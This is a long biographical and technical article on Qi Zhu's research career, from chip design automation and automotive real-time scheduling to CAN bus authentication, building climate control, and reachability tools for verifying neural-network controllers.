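# Qi Zhu's career from design automation to learning-enabled systems

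## Berkeley and Intel: design automation for chips and cars, 2003 to 2011

Qi Zhu is an engineer who works on the safety of machines that run partly on learned software, which gets its behaviour from training data instead of from rules a programmer wrote. The *People* page of his research group, the NU IDEAS Lab, lists him as a Professor in the Department of Electrical and Computer Engineering at Northwestern University.

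Zhu's first field was electronic design automation (EDA), the software and algorithms used to design, optimise and check chips and electronic systems. A large chip holds billions of transistors, far too many for people to arrange by hand. Engineers describe what the chip should do, and EDA programs translate that description into logic gates, place the gates, route the wires and check that the result still matches the description.

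Many chips end up in embedded systems, which are computers built into a larger machine, such as a car or an air conditioner, to control it. When those computers sense and control a physical process in a feedback loop, engineers call the whole a cyber-physical system (CPS). A cruise controller, for example, measures the car's speed, compares it with the speed the driver set and adjusts the throttle, many times a second. It can calculate correctly and still fail by acting too late, because the right correction for half a second ago may be wrong now.

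Testing can reveal design errors only in the cases engineers try. Even a small circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible pairs of inputs, too many to test. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement in every case its model covers. The proof applies only to the model, so if the model leaves out delays, the proof gives no assurance about timing.

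According to his CV, Zhu earned a bachelor's degree in computer science and technology from Tsinghua University in 2003 and a Ph.D. in electrical engineering and computer sciences from the University of California, Berkeley, in 2008. He then worked as a research scientist at Intel's Strategic CAD (computer-aided design) Laboratories from October 2008 to August 2011. Several researchers publish under the name Qi Zhu, but IEEE CEDA, the design-automation council of the engineering society IEEE, lists the same two degrees for the Northwestern professor.

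Zhu's earliest papers are about chip wiring. Wires on a chip traditionally run only horizontally and vertically, but the routing algorithms he published in 2004 and 2005 with Hai Zhou, Tong Jing, Xianlong Hong and Yang Yang also allow diagonals. Joining two points that are three units apart horizontally and four vertically takes 7 units of conventional wire, but only about 5.2 if the wire can turn by 45 degrees. Joining many points is much harder, because the shortest network may require extra junctions away from those points.

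At Berkeley, Zhu's constant co-author was Alberto Sangiovanni-Vincentelli, a professor there and a co-founder of the EDA companies Cadence and Synopsys. Zhu's own page lists five conference papers from 2005 to 2007, all written with Sangiovanni-Vincentelli. Two of them, one on chip design and the other on cars, won best paper awards in successive years at the Design Automation Conference, a leading meeting of the field. The two men were still publishing together in 2015, when Zhu was supervising doctoral students of his own.

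### Merging gates when the difference never shows

*SAT Sweeping Using Local Observability Don't-Cares* (Zhu, Kitchen and colleagues, 2006) starts from the AND-inverter graph, a standard representation of a logic circuit. Each node computes the AND of two signals (1 if both are 1, otherwise 0), and any wire may flip its signal. These two operations can express any logic function, but the graphs tend to be very redundant, with several nodes doing the same job.

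SAT sweeping removes duplicate nodes from a circuit, working from its inputs towards its outputs. A lookup table catches nodes that have identical inputs (structural hashing). The program then simulates the circuit on sample inputs and rules out any pair of nodes that give different values. For each remaining pair, it calls a satisfiability solver, or SAT solver, which searches for an input that makes a logical formula true. The formula states that the two nodes give different values, so if no input satisfies it, the solver has formally proved them equivalent and the program merges them.

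The 2006 paper loosens the condition for a merge. Two nodes may differ on some inputs and still be interchangeable, provided that the rest of the circuit hides the difference. Engineers call such inputs observability don't-cares. A circuit of four AND gates is enough to see the effect. Its inputs are a, b and c, and its gates are:

- u = a AND b, which is also one of the circuit's outputs
- v = b AND c
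- m = a AND c
- y = v AND m, the other output

When b is 0, both u and v are 0. The remaining cases, with b equal to 1, are these:

| a | c | u | v | m | y with v | y with u in place of v |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Ordinary SAT sweeping does not merge u and v, because they differ in the two middle rows. In both of those rows m is 0, which forces y to 0 regardless of v. The program can therefore feed u into the last gate and delete v, reducing the circuit from four gates to three. It cannot replace u with v, because that would corrupt the output that reads u directly. This restriction does not apply to equivalent nodes, since either can replace the other.

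Finding every don't-care would mean tracing each difference all the way to the outputs, which would take too much computation on a large circuit. The algorithm therefore limits how far past a node it searches, which is why the paper's title includes the word "local". It misses some merges but still finds a large fraction of them, according to the paper. On industrial benchmark circuits, Zhu and colleagues report "significantly more graph simplification" for a moderate increase in computing effort, though their abstract gives no percentage for either. The smaller graph also reduces the work in later steps.

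### How often a car's computers should run

In *Period Optimization for Hard Real-time Distributed Automotive Systems*, Davare, Zhu and colleagues (2007) turn from gates to the computers in cars. A car contains dozens of electronic control units (ECUs), small computers that exchange messages over shared wires called buses. A safety function such as adaptive cruise control spans several ECUs. One task reads the radar, a message carries the reading across a bus, another task computes the response, and the chain continues to the brakes. The chain has to finish before a deadline, but each task and message runs on its own clock and competes with others for its ECU or bus.

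Each task or message has a period T, the interval at which it starts. It also has a worst-case response time R, the longest it can take from start to finish when everything with higher priority gets in its way. The worst-case delay along a path is the sum of both over every task and message on it:

L = Σ (Rᵢ + Tᵢ)

The period is in the sum because the tasks do not wait for each other. A task may start an instant before fresh data arrives, and then the data sits until the task's next start, one full period later. On a processor where an urgent task can interrupt a less urgent one, the response time follows from

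Rᵢ = Cᵢ + Σ ⌈Rᵢ / Tⱼ⌉ · Cⱼ

where C is the longest time a task needs when it has the processor to itself, the sum runs over all tasks j with higher priority on the same processor, and the brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. The rounded fraction counts how many times task j can interrupt. R appears on both sides, so one starts with a low guess and recalculates until the value stops changing.

The two formulas pull against each other. A shorter period means less waiting for data, but the task then runs more often and interrupts the tasks below it more often. Zhao, Gala and Zeng, in *A Unified Framework for Period and Priority Optimization in Distributed Hard Real-Time* (2018), restate the latency formula and give a small system on which one can follow the arithmetic. Four tasks share one processor:

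| Task | Running time C | Longest allowed period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 20 |
| 3 | 10 | 40 |
| 4 | 3 | 100 |

Data passes from task 2 to task 3, and the path has a deadline of 63. Suppose that task 1 has the highest priority and task 4 the lowest, and that every task runs at its longest allowed period. Task 2 then has a response time of 3 + 2 = 5. Task 3 has a response time of 10 + 2·2 + 1·3 = 17, because task 1 interrupts it twice and task 2 once. The path takes 5 + 20 + 17 + 40 = 82, which is too long. Cutting task 3's period from 40 to 21 brings the total to exactly 63 but raises processor load from 63% to about 86%.

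Spreading the cut over both tasks is worse. With a period of 10, task 2 interrupts task 3 twice instead of once, which raises task 3's response time from 17 to 20. Task 3 then needs a period of 28 to meet the deadline, and the load reaches 89%. An engineer can work this out by hand for four tasks, but a vehicle has hundreds of tasks and messages, and changing any period can affect many paths.

Davare and colleagues ran the search with geometric programming, a method for problems whose terms are products of powers of positive variables. Taking logarithms of the variables makes such a problem convex, so a solver cannot get stuck at a solution that is only better than its neighbours. The rounded fraction ⌈Rᵢ / Tⱼ⌉ makes the problem non-convex. Representing the rounding exactly takes a number of whole-number variables that grows with the square of the number of tasks, and the problem soon becomes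 too big to solve. The 2007 method therefore replaces the rounded fraction with Rᵢ / Tⱼ + α, where α is a correction for each pair of tasks. In the example, task 1 can interrupt task 3 twice while the plain fraction is 17/10 = 1.7, so the right correction is 0.3. Since the right corrections aren't known in advance, the program guesses them, solves the convex problem, computes the true response times for the resulting periods, and adjusts the corrections. It repeats this until the error is small enough or it reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

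The industrial case was an experimental vehicle with active safety features. Zhao and colleagues report that it had 29 ECUs on four buses, 92 tasks, 192 messages and 222 separate paths with deadlines. No ECU or bus could exceed 70% load, to leave room for later additions, and in nine pairs of tasks, one task's period had to be a whole multiple of the other's. The designers' initial periods and priorities met none of the end-to-end deadlines. The 2007 abstract calls the method "both effective and efficient" on this case and on an example from the literature.

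Zhao and colleagues, including Zeng, later reran the method to compare it with their own exact algorithm. They made one change to the vehicle problem, treating the designers' initial periods as upper limits. Zeng had by then written several papers with Zhu, so the comparison comes from a collaborator, though one presenting a competing method. They scored each method by the sum of all worst-case response times, where lower is better.

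| Problem | 2007 iterative method | Exact optimum (2018 method) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vehicle, multiples fixed | 541,767 in 186 s | 541,708 in 24 s |
| Vehicle, multiples free to vary | 533,770 in 1,000 s | 532,938 in 6 s |
| Smaller fault-tolerant system | 51,600 in 9.3 s | 50,656 in 0.3 s |

The approximation lost very little on the vehicle, about a hundredth of one percent in the first row. The exact version of the 2007 formulation ran out of memory there before finding a solution. The iterative method, however, is not guaranteed to converge. In the first run it found its best answer after 39 seconds, then alternated between a workable and an unworkable set of periods until it reached the limit of 15 rounds.

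Taking the priorities as given, as the 2007 method did, caused a much larger loss. When Zhao and colleagues let their program choose priorities along with periods, the vehicle's score fell by about 45%, to 300,156. Zhu was also working on that part of the problem, and in December 2007 he published a paper with Wei Zheng, Marco Di Natale and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli on choosing priorities and deciding which ECU should run each task.

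### Mapping, Metropolis and Metro II

Both of those choices are part of mapping, which means deciding which processor runs each software task, which network link carries each message, and what priority each one gets. Mapping was the broader subject of Zhu's work at Berkeley. It is a central step in platform-based design, in which engineers describe what a system should do separately from the hardware that will do it, then fit one onto the other. This separation lets a team try the same function on several architectures without rewriting it.

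With this approach, it can be unclear whether a function fits the hardware. A video encoder, for example, may be described as processes that pass data through queues of unlimited length, while real hardware has small, fixed memories. In the 172-page book *Mapping in Platform-Based Design*, Zhu (2010) proposes a formal procedure in two stages. The designer first finds a common semantics, a set of rules about computation and communication that the descriptions of the function and the hardware both obey, and chooses the basic operations in which to express them. This choice fixes the level of detail. Mapping then becomes a covering problem, in which each hardware component can carry out certain groups of operations at a certain cost, and the program searches for the lowest-cost set of components that covers the whole function.

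Chip designers had long used covering in this way to turn abstract logic into gates from a manufacturer's library. The book applies the idea to processors and buses. This is its main contribution, because once mapping is a well-defined optimisation problem, a program can search for a good answer where an engineer would otherwise rely on experience. The procedure is general, and the book applies it in two very different domains. Its drawback is the modelling it requires first, since an optimum means little if the common semantics leaves out something the hardware does.

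Much of this was joint work with Abhijit Davare, the first author of the period paper. Davare's home page lists Sangiovanni-Vincentelli as his doctoral adviser and automated mapping for embedded systems with several kinds of processor as his dissertation topic. His publication list includes papers on mapping with Zhu and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli from 2006 and 2008, and lists the 2010 book as joint work with Zhu. In 2005 the three had also worked with John Moondanos to compare ways to run a JPEG image encoder on the MXP5800, an Intel media processor.

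The Berkeley group tried out mappings in Metropolis, a software framework for modelling systems made of different kinds of parts and for simulating, verifying and synthesising designs. Zhu contributed to Metropolis and tested the two-stage procedure in it. The case studies also showed what Metropolis lacked and, according to the book, motivated its successor, Metro II. Zhu co-wrote the 2007 conference paper that presented the next-generation framework and a 2008 technical report on how Metro II executes a mapped design. The title of the 2013 journal article on Metro II described the framework as a design environment for cyber-physical systems.

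### Intel, 2008 to 2011

There is little public information about Zhu's three years at Intel. On his page for the Design Automation for Cyber-Physical Systems Lab period, he describes them in one sentence, as work on methods and tools for modelling Intel's systems-on-chip and exploring possible designs. A system-on-chip puts processors, memory and special-purpose circuits on a single piece of silicon. Modelling one at system level means describing what each component does and roughly how long it takes, so that engineers can compare arrangements before anyone designs the circuits. The work is close to the mapping problem he had studied at Berkeley. He doesn't mention any results or name a product that used it.

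Zhu continued to collaborate with Sangiovanni-Vincentelli on the papers his page lists for 2009 and 2010. Two are about optimising extensibility, a measure of how much longer the tasks in a vehicle or an aircraft could run before the system broke a design constraint. A manufacturer that keeps a model in production for years needs this slack to add functions without redesigning the electronics. A third paper, from December 2010, written with Yang Yang, Alessandro Pinto and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli, describes a design flow for automation and control systems in buildings.

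## UC Riverside: timing, security and energy in cyber-physical systems, 2011 to 2017

In August 2011 Zhu left Intel to become an assistant professor of electrical and computer engineering at the University of California, Riverside, which promoted him to associate professor in July 2017. He continued his Berkeley work on fitting functions onto hardware so that everything finishes on time, and began working on protecting cars from attackers and saving energy in buildings.

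Zhu's CV lists Peng Deng as his first PhD graduate, in 2016. Deng worked on generating software for cyber-physical systems. Bowen Zheng and Tianshu Wei joined Zhu's group in 2013, and Zheng worked mainly on security and Wei on energy. Hengyi Liang and Shuyue Lan followed in 2015 and Zhilu Wang in 2016. Lan had a second adviser, Amit Roy-Chowdhury, with whom Zhu had published a paper on detecting pedestrians in images. After moving to Northwestern, Zhu continued to chair the committee for Zheng's Riverside dissertation, *Cross-Layer Design of Reliable and Secure Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018).

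In 2017 the IEEE's technical committee on cyber-physical systems gave Zhu its early-career award. The same year he won a Humboldt Research Fellowship for Experienced Researchers, which pays for scholars from abroad to do research in Germany.

### Timing contracts

In 2016 Zhu received a CAREER award, a US National Science Foundation grant for promising early-career researchers, for a project called "Software Synthesis with Timing Contracts for Cyber-Physical Systems". The project was motivated by how engineers choose deadlines. According to the Design Automation for Cyber-Physical Systems Lab's *Research* page, they often set them ad hoc, without calculating how a stricter deadline would harm other parts of the design.

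As in his Berkeley work, Zhu describes what a system does separately from the hardware and software that do it. A timing contract is a limit on timing that both descriptions share. For example, if the limit from sensor to brake is 24 milliseconds, the control engineers show that the car behaves properly whenever the response arrives within that time, and the software engineers show that the response always arrives in time. In his *SOlSTICe* slides (2016), named after the project's acronym, Zhu places the contract between the two descriptions, and the designer can move it in either direction.

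Suppose a braking task needs 4 milliseconds of processor time and no other task can interrupt it. The latency formula from the Berkeley work gives a worst-case delay of 4 milliseconds plus one period. Other tasks already use 35% of the processor, and the manufacturer allows total use of 70%.

| Contract | Period | Load from braking | Total load |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 ms | 10 ms | 40% | 75% |
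| 24 ms | 20 ms | 20% | 55% |

The software does not fit under the 14-millisecond contract. Relaxing the contract to 24 milliseconds makes it fit and leaves 15 percentage points for later features, but a car moving at 30 metres a second then travels another 30 centimetres before the brakes respond. The control engineers have to judge whether that extra distance is acceptable, given what the looser limit allows.

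Deng, Zhu, Davare and three others automated a trade-off of this kind in a 2016 journal article. They used geometric programming, as the 2007 period method had, but looked for periods that gave good control as well as met the deadlines. Zhu's slides include a plot of control error against sampling frequency with a fitted exponential curve. On such a curve, each further increase in frequency reduces the error by less, so a program can slow down the loops that would lose little accuracy. Zhu reports a significant improvement in control with every deadline still guaranteed.

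Choosing the contracts was one of the project's three research themes. Zhu called a contract horizontal if it balanced competing goals at one level of the design, as in the braking example, and vertical if it divided a limit among lower-level parts. A vertical contract might split the 24 milliseconds into 6 for sensing, 10 for the network and 8 for control, so that a different team could design each part. The difficulty, according to Zhu's *CAREER* poster (2016), is estimating how much time a part will need before anyone has designed it.

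The task generation and mapping theme addressed an earlier step than the Berkeley papers, which started from a given list of tasks. Engineers usually begin with a block diagram of the control function and then have to decide which blocks go into which task. Suppose one block needs 2 milliseconds of processor time every 10 milliseconds and another needs 12 every 100. Together they use only 32% of the processor's time. But if both go into a single task that starts every 10 milliseconds, the task overruns whenever both blocks are due, because it needs 14 milliseconds. If they are separate tasks and the fast one can interrupt the slow one, the slow block finishes within 16 milliseconds and both blocks finish on time. Zhu also wanted the program to find the bottleneck when no arrangement works and suggest which timing constraint to relax.

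The remaining theme was co-simulation, which means running the function and hardware models together to check the contracts. Formulas for worst-case delay are fast enough to guide a search but are of little use for predicting how a vehicle moves. Zhu's design flow therefore alternated between the optimiser and Ptolemy, a simulator that estimated the control performance of each proposed set of periods.

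Zhu's original *CAREER* listing gives the Riverside grant, number 1553757, a term of 15 January 2016 to 31 December 2020. The project moved with him to Northwestern on 1 January 2018 under a new number, 1834701. An early Northwestern listing kept the 2020 end date, but a later one gives 31 December 2023. Zhu's 2021 *CAREER* poster still shows the three themes, but much of it is about verifying neural networks.

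### Authentication codes on a crowded bus

Most cars carry their internal messages over the Controller Area Network (CAN), a bus with no direct support for secure communication. An electronic control unit (ECU) that receives a braking command cannot tell whether the right computer sent it. *Design Automation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Seshia, Hu and colleagues, 2016), an overview that Zhu co-wrote, cites two studies in which researchers broke into the engine and brake controls of a production car through this bus.

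The usual defence is a message authentication code, a short string of bits that the sender computes from the message and a secret key. The receiver has the same key, repeats the computation and rejects the message if the results differ. An attacker without the key can only guess the code, and the chance of guessing correctly is one in 256 for an 8-bit code and about one in 4.3 billion for a 32-bit code.

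Longer codes are safer, but they take up room on the bus. A standard CAN message holds up to 8 bytes of data, and a message with n bytes takes up to 55 + 10n bits. Four bytes of data thus take up to 95 bits, or 135 with a 4-byte code. If a car sends 60 such messages every 20 milliseconds over a 500,000-bit-per-second bus, adding the codes raises the load from 57% to 81%. Urgent messages also delay less urgent ones for longer, so some messages that met their deadlines before the codes were added may miss them afterwards.

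A designer can reduce the bus load by changing the mapping of tasks to ECUs. Two tasks on the same ECU can exchange data through its memory, so their messages don't cross the bus and need no codes. If the designer rearranges the tasks so that 20 of the 60 messages stay inside an ECU, the bus load falls to 54%, even with codes on the other 40. However, the ECU becomes busier, and its own tasks may run late. A designer who fixes the mapping before adding the codes can't make this trade-off.

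Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2013) therefore chose mapping and security together in *Security-Aware Mapping for CAN-Based Real-Time Distributed Automotive Systems*. They used authentication codes against masquerade attacks, in which one sender pretends to be another. They formulated the problem as a mixed-integer linear program, a kind of optimisation in which some unknowns must be whole numbers, such as 1 if a task runs on a certain ECU and 0 if it does not. They believed this was the first work in automotive design automation to put security and safety into one formulation, and reported that it was effective on an industrial case study.

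Chung-Wei Lin, Zheng, Zhu and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli then extended the method in *Security-Aware Design Methodology and Optimization for Automotive Systems* (2015). The paper appeared in *ACM Transactions on Design Automation of Electronic Systems*. The TerraSwarm Research Center (2016), which paid for part of the work, announced that the paper had won the journal's best paper award for the year.

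Besides CAN, the article covers networks that give each sender fixed time slots. On these networks, a sender can use a secret key and publish it later. Receivers store the message, wait for the key and then check the code. They cannot forge messages with the key, because it is no longer valid for new messages by the time they learn it. Every message has to wait for its key, so the designer must choose how often to release keys along with the mapping and the network schedule.

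The article's third application is radio communication between vehicles. If 100 nearby cars each broadcast their position ten times a second, a car receives 1,000 messages a second. If each security check takes 2 milliseconds, one processor can check only half of those messages.

In their experiments, Lin and colleagues found secure designs that met every design constraint, and they concluded that engineers must consider security during design. The arithmetic of the bus supports this conclusion. Under any mapping, though, the codes stop an intruder who has reached only the bus, but not one who has taken over an ECU that holds the key.

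Zheng, Deng, Rajasekhar Anguluri, Zhu and Fabio Pasqualetti added control quality to the same calculation in 2016. They encrypted messages to defend against an eavesdropper. Seshia and colleagues explain that the method links the control design to the hardware through two choices, the sampling period of each control task and which messages to encrypt. Encrypting more messages adds work for the processor, which may force longer sampling periods and so make the control worse. Zhu's 2016 poster plots the best available compromises, from the design with the best control to the one with the best security.

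### Buildings, and a first learned controller

Zhu's other application was heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC). A 2013 paper by Mehdi Maasoumy, Zhu, Cheng Li, Forrest Meggers and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli won the best paper award at the International Conference on Cyber-Physical Systems. Engineers normally choose a building's control algorithm and temperature sensors separately, but Maasoumy and colleagues chose them together, aiming to reduce energy use within limits on cost and comfort. They found that the right algorithm depends significantly on the number, location and accuracy of the sensors. An algorithm that looks best with perfect readings may therefore be wrong for a building with a few cheap sensors.

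Wei's first papers with Zhu used model predictive control. The controller uses a mathematical model of the building to predict the next few hours under different plans, carries out the first step of the best plan and then plans again. The model treats the building like an electrical circuit, in which insulation resists the flow of heat and walls store it. Wei, Zhu and Maasoumy used this method to schedule heating, electric-car charging and battery storage together, and Seshia and colleagues report that it significantly reduced energy consumption and peak demand. But how well the controller works depends on how accurate its model is. A simple circuit leaves out much of a real building, and fitting a detailed model to measurements can take a lot of work.

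In June 2017 Wei, Yanzhi Wang and Zhu presented "Deep Reinforcement Learning for HVAC Control in Smart Buildings" at the Design Automation Conference. The paper is an early example of Zhu's work on learned controllers. In reinforcement learning, a controller observes the state of the system at each step, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward, learning by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible.

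For an office, the state could be the indoor temperature, the weather and the time of day. The actions could be different heating levels, and the reward could be minus the sum of the energy bill and a penalty for discomfort. Suppose the office is cold at 6 a.m. and staff arrive at 7. Heating at 6 costs 2, and keeping the room warm at 7 costs another 1. Waiting until 7 costs nothing at first, but the system must then run at full power, which costs 3, and the staff's discomfort adds a penalty of 5. A program that considered only the first hour would wait, because a reward of 0 is better than −2. Over both hours, heating early is better, with a total reward of −3 compared with −8 for waiting.

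The program must therefore learn the value of an action, which includes the rewards that come later. One common rule is

Q(s, a) = r + max Q(s′, a′)

where Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, r is the immediate reward, and the last term is the value of the best action in the next state s′. For heating at 6 a.m. this gives −2 + (−1) = −3. The program starts with poor estimates and corrects them after each try. There are far too many combinations of temperature, weather and hour to list in a table, so in deep reinforcement learning a neural network estimates the values.

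Reinforcement learning is attractive for buildings because nobody has to model how heat moves through the walls. The drawback is that the reward penalizes discomfort without ruling it out. If energy becomes expensive enough, the program that earns the most reward will let the office go cold. People in an office can tolerate that, but a car's controller must never cross certain limits, whatever the reward.

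### What the 2017 overview made of learned components

Sanjit Seshia, Shiyan Hu, Wenchao Li and Zhu published their overview online in December 2016 and in print in September 2017. (Li later worked with Zhu on verifying neural-network controllers.) They asked why cyber-physical systems still had no widely shared design method like the one EDA had given chip engineers. They attributed this to a combination of seven characteristics. These systems mix continuous physics with step-by-step computation, contain very different kinds of parts, spread across networks, keep growing in size, face a changing and sometimes hostile environment, adapt to it, and often share control with people. Chip designers face some of these problems too, but a driver-assistance system has to handle physics, traffic, a human driver and machine learning all at once.

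The human driver alone poses a serious difficulty. Seshia and colleagues cite a Google report of 272 occasions between September 2014 and November 2015 when the company's self-driving technology failed and the driver had to take over immediately. They also cite a study in which drivers needed 5 to 8 seconds to take over safely and comfortably. A car travelling at 30 metres a second covers 150 to 240 metres in that time, so the automatic controller has to predict problems and keep the car safe until the driver is ready.

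The four accepted that engineers cannot write a good model of everything a self-driving car will meet, so such a car has to learn from data. But they also wanted to keep mathematical models, because formal proofs depend on them. They thought that learned components make mistakes even when they work as intended, and that they are only as accurate as their training data.

Seshia and colleagues proposed three lines of research under the name "trustworthy machine learning". A learned component should give a reason for each prediction, in a form that a program can check against safety conditions worked out in advance. Engineers need a way to specify what "correct" means, and they should generate training and test data systematically, ideally with guarantees about what the component will learn.

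That last request is the hardest, because formal verification starts from a stated requirement. Engineers can specify exactly what a circuit that adds two numbers must do, but nobody can write a formula that is true of every image containing a pedestrian and false of all others. Seshia and colleagues suggested stating the requirement for the whole system instead. "The car never hits a pedestrian" can be defined in terms of positions and speeds, and an engineer can then work backwards to what the learned part must get right. In 2016 they called the topic "nascent" and could point to only a few proposals.

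## Northwestern: proving what a neural-network controller will do, from 2018

Zhu moved to Northwestern around the start of 2018. His CAREER grant transferred there on 1 January. *Codesign Methodologies and Tools for Cyber–Physical Systems* (Zhu and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli, 2018), submitted in July, lists his address as Northwestern.

The 2017 overview had left open how to prove anything about a system with a learned part, and Zhu took up that problem at Northwestern. As the overview had suggested, the requirement would apply to the whole system. For example, a car must stop before it reaches a wall.

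In a neural-network controlled system, a neural network steers a physical process, called the plant, at fixed intervals. The network might read the plant's state every 0.2 seconds, compute a control value such as a braking force, and hold that value until the next reading. Differential equations describe how the plant's state changes between readings.

Engineers rarely know the exact starting state, so a safety proof has to cover every possible one. The reachable set contains every state the system can get into from those starting states, and the system is safe if none of them is unsafe. No algorithm can compute this set exactly for every nonlinear system, so tools compute an overapproximation, a set that is certain to contain the true one and is usually larger. If the overapproximation contains no unsafe states, the system is safe, but if it does contain some, the result is inconclusive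 because the system may never reach them.

### The collaborators

A team of five developed Zhu's first tool for this problem. Chao Huang was a postdoctoral researcher in Zhu's group with a doctorate from Nanjing University, according to Huang's personal page, and had already published on proving the safety of systems with random behaviour. Wenchao Li and Jiameng Fan were at Boston University. Li had published with Zhu since 2015 and co-written the 2017 overview. Xin Chen, at the University of Dayton, had written Flow* with two colleagues. The team built on Flow*, which computes reachable sets for systems described by differential equations. Chen had also co-written the 2019 paper on Sherlock, one of the tools theirs would compete with.

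Huang later taught at Liverpool. According to the University of Southampton's *Doctor Chao Huang*, Huang has been an associate professor at Southampton since February 2024 and holds an honorary post at Northwestern. NU IDEAS Lab lists several joint papers by Huang and Zhu from 2024. Li was still at Boston University and Chen was at Dayton when Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) published *POLAR-Express*, a later tool from the same group.

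### Why a range of outputs is not enough

The simplest way to compute a reachable set combines two existing kinds of software. One finds the range of the network's outputs over the current set of states, and the other computes where the plant can go under any output in that range. But the range does not show which output goes with which state.

Suppose the state is a single number x, and at each step the controller adds u = −x/2 to x, which halves it. If x starts between 0.8 and 1, u is between −0.5 and −0.4. A program that tracks only these two ranges has to allow for x = 0.8 together with u = −0.5, even though the controller's output at x = 0.8 is −0.4.

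| Step | True range of x | Range computed from separate bounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.8 to 1 | 0.8 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.2 to 0.25 | 0 to 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.1 to 0.125 | −0.225 to 0.45 |

If negative values of x are unsafe, the program can no longer prove safety at step 3, even though x is never negative. The computed range grows by half at every step. After ten steps it is 11.5 wide, while the true range is 0.0002 wide.

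A rough description of u as a function of x works much better. If u is within 0.01 of −x/2, then the next state is within 0.01 of x/2, and the width of the computed range settles at 0.04. A polynomial with an error interval is called a Taylor model, after the Taylor expansion, a polynomial that matches a function's value and derivatives at one point. Flow* already used Taylor models for the plant, so the team needed one for the network.

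### ReachNN: a polynomial in place of the network

Each neuron in a network multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds them up, and passes the sum through an activation function. ReLU, a common choice, turns negative sums into 0 and leaves other sums unchanged, while sigmoid and tanh are smooth S-shaped curves. In 2019 Sherlock handled only ReLU networks, and another tool, Verisig, handled only sigmoid and tanh networks.

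Huang, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *ReachNN*, required only that the network have a Lipschitz constant. This is a number L such that two outputs never differ by more than L times the distance between their inputs. Networks made from any mixture of the three activation functions have one. At each control step, the method works as follows:

1. Draw a box around the current set of states.
2. Approximate the network on that box by a Bernstein polynomial.
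3. Bound the largest gap between the polynomial and the network.
4. Give the polynomial and the bound to Flow*, which computes every state the plant can pass through before the next reading.
5. Start the next step from the set where this one ends.

For a function f of one variable between 0 and 1, the Bernstein polynomial of degree d is

B(x) = Σ f(k/d) · C(d, k) · xᵏ · (1 − x)ᵈ⁻ᵏ

where k runs from 0 to d and C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from d. It is a weighted average of f at d + 1 evenly spaced points, and the points nearest x count most. The formula uses only values of f and never its slope, so it works for ReLU, which has a corner at 0 and no slope there.

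A known theorem bounds the gap between the network and the polynomial in advance, but very loosely. For two state variables, a Lipschitz constant L of 1 and a box 0.1 wide, guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.001 would take a polynomial of degree 5,000 in each variable. Huang and colleagues therefore measured the gap by cutting the box into small cells and comparing the two functions at the centre of each. Between a cell's centre and any other point in the cell, each function can change by at most L times half the cell's diagonal, so adding L times the whole diagonal to the largest measured gap gives a bound that holds everywhere in the box.

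To keep the added amount below a chosen δ, the number of cuts along each axis has to be

p = L × width × √m / δ

rounded up, where m is the number of state variables. With L = 1, a width of 0.1 and δ = 0.001, two variables need 142 cuts per axis, or 20,164 samples. Four variables need 200 cuts per axis, which makes 1.6 billion samples, and the tool has to repeat the work at every control step.

A large Lipschitz constant makes this worse. The team tried a network that balances a pendulum on a moving cart, a system with four state variables. Their estimate of L was 874.5, and the error bound became useless by the tenth step. They then trained a second network to imitate the first, with a penalty on large Lipschitz constants, and got L down to 14.7. By the sampling rule, this reduces the number of samples needed for the same box and δ by a factor of about 12 million. The computed sets became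 much tighter, and the new network controlled the pendulum about as well as the first. In November 2019, Fan, Huang and colleagues also presented a paper on "verification-aware knowledge distillation", which trains one network to imitate another with verification in mind.

### What ReachNN could and could not prove

The team tested ReachNN on six small systems with four controllers each. Benchmark 1 has two state variables and controllers with two hidden layers of 20 neurons. The task was to prove that every starting state in a square 0.1 wide ends up in a target rectangle after 35 control steps.

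ReachNN took 589 seconds to find a proof for the controller that mixed ReLU and tanh. Neither Sherlock nor Verisig could analyse this network, and the sets computed from output ranges alone had grown too large to be useful within 25 steps. ReachNN was much slower than Sherlock on the pure ReLU controller, taking 3,184 seconds to Sherlock's 41. Its result for the tanh controller was inconclusive, and Verisig also failed on that one.

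ReachNN proved that the system reached its target in 16 of the 24 cases. Its generality was an advance, since no competing tool could be applied to more than half of the cases. But it was slow even with two to four state variables. On benchmark 6, it ran for nine hours on a sigmoid controller without producing a proof, while Verisig produced one in 34 seconds. Huang and colleagues attributed the long running times mainly to the number of samples.

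### From sampling the network to sampling one neuron

The gap at one cell's centre does not depend on any other cell, so a graphics processor can check many cells at once. Fan, Huang and colleagues (2020) used this in ReachNN*, which settled the ReLU case of benchmark 1 in 29 seconds. The number of samples still grew exponentially with the number of variables, and ReachNN* ran out of memory on a 16-gigabyte machine for benchmark 6, which has four variables. The sigmoid controller took 13,350 seconds on a 128-gigabyte machine.

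Other groups soon built faster tools than ReachNN*. *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (2022) changed how the controller was trained, and reports a tool that ran up to 2,500 times faster on one core than ReachNN* did on 32 cores. In *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems*, Zhang, Ruan and Xu (2023) searched directly for the highest and lowest value each state variable could reach. They report an average speed 768 times that of ReachNN*.

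By then, Zhu's group had stopped approximating the whole network at once. *POLAR* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2021) carries a Taylor model through the network one layer at a time. A layer's weighted sums are easy to apply to a polynomial, so only the activation functions need approximating. Each of these has just one input, so one-variable Bernstein polynomials are enough, and adding a state variable no longer multiplies the number of samples.

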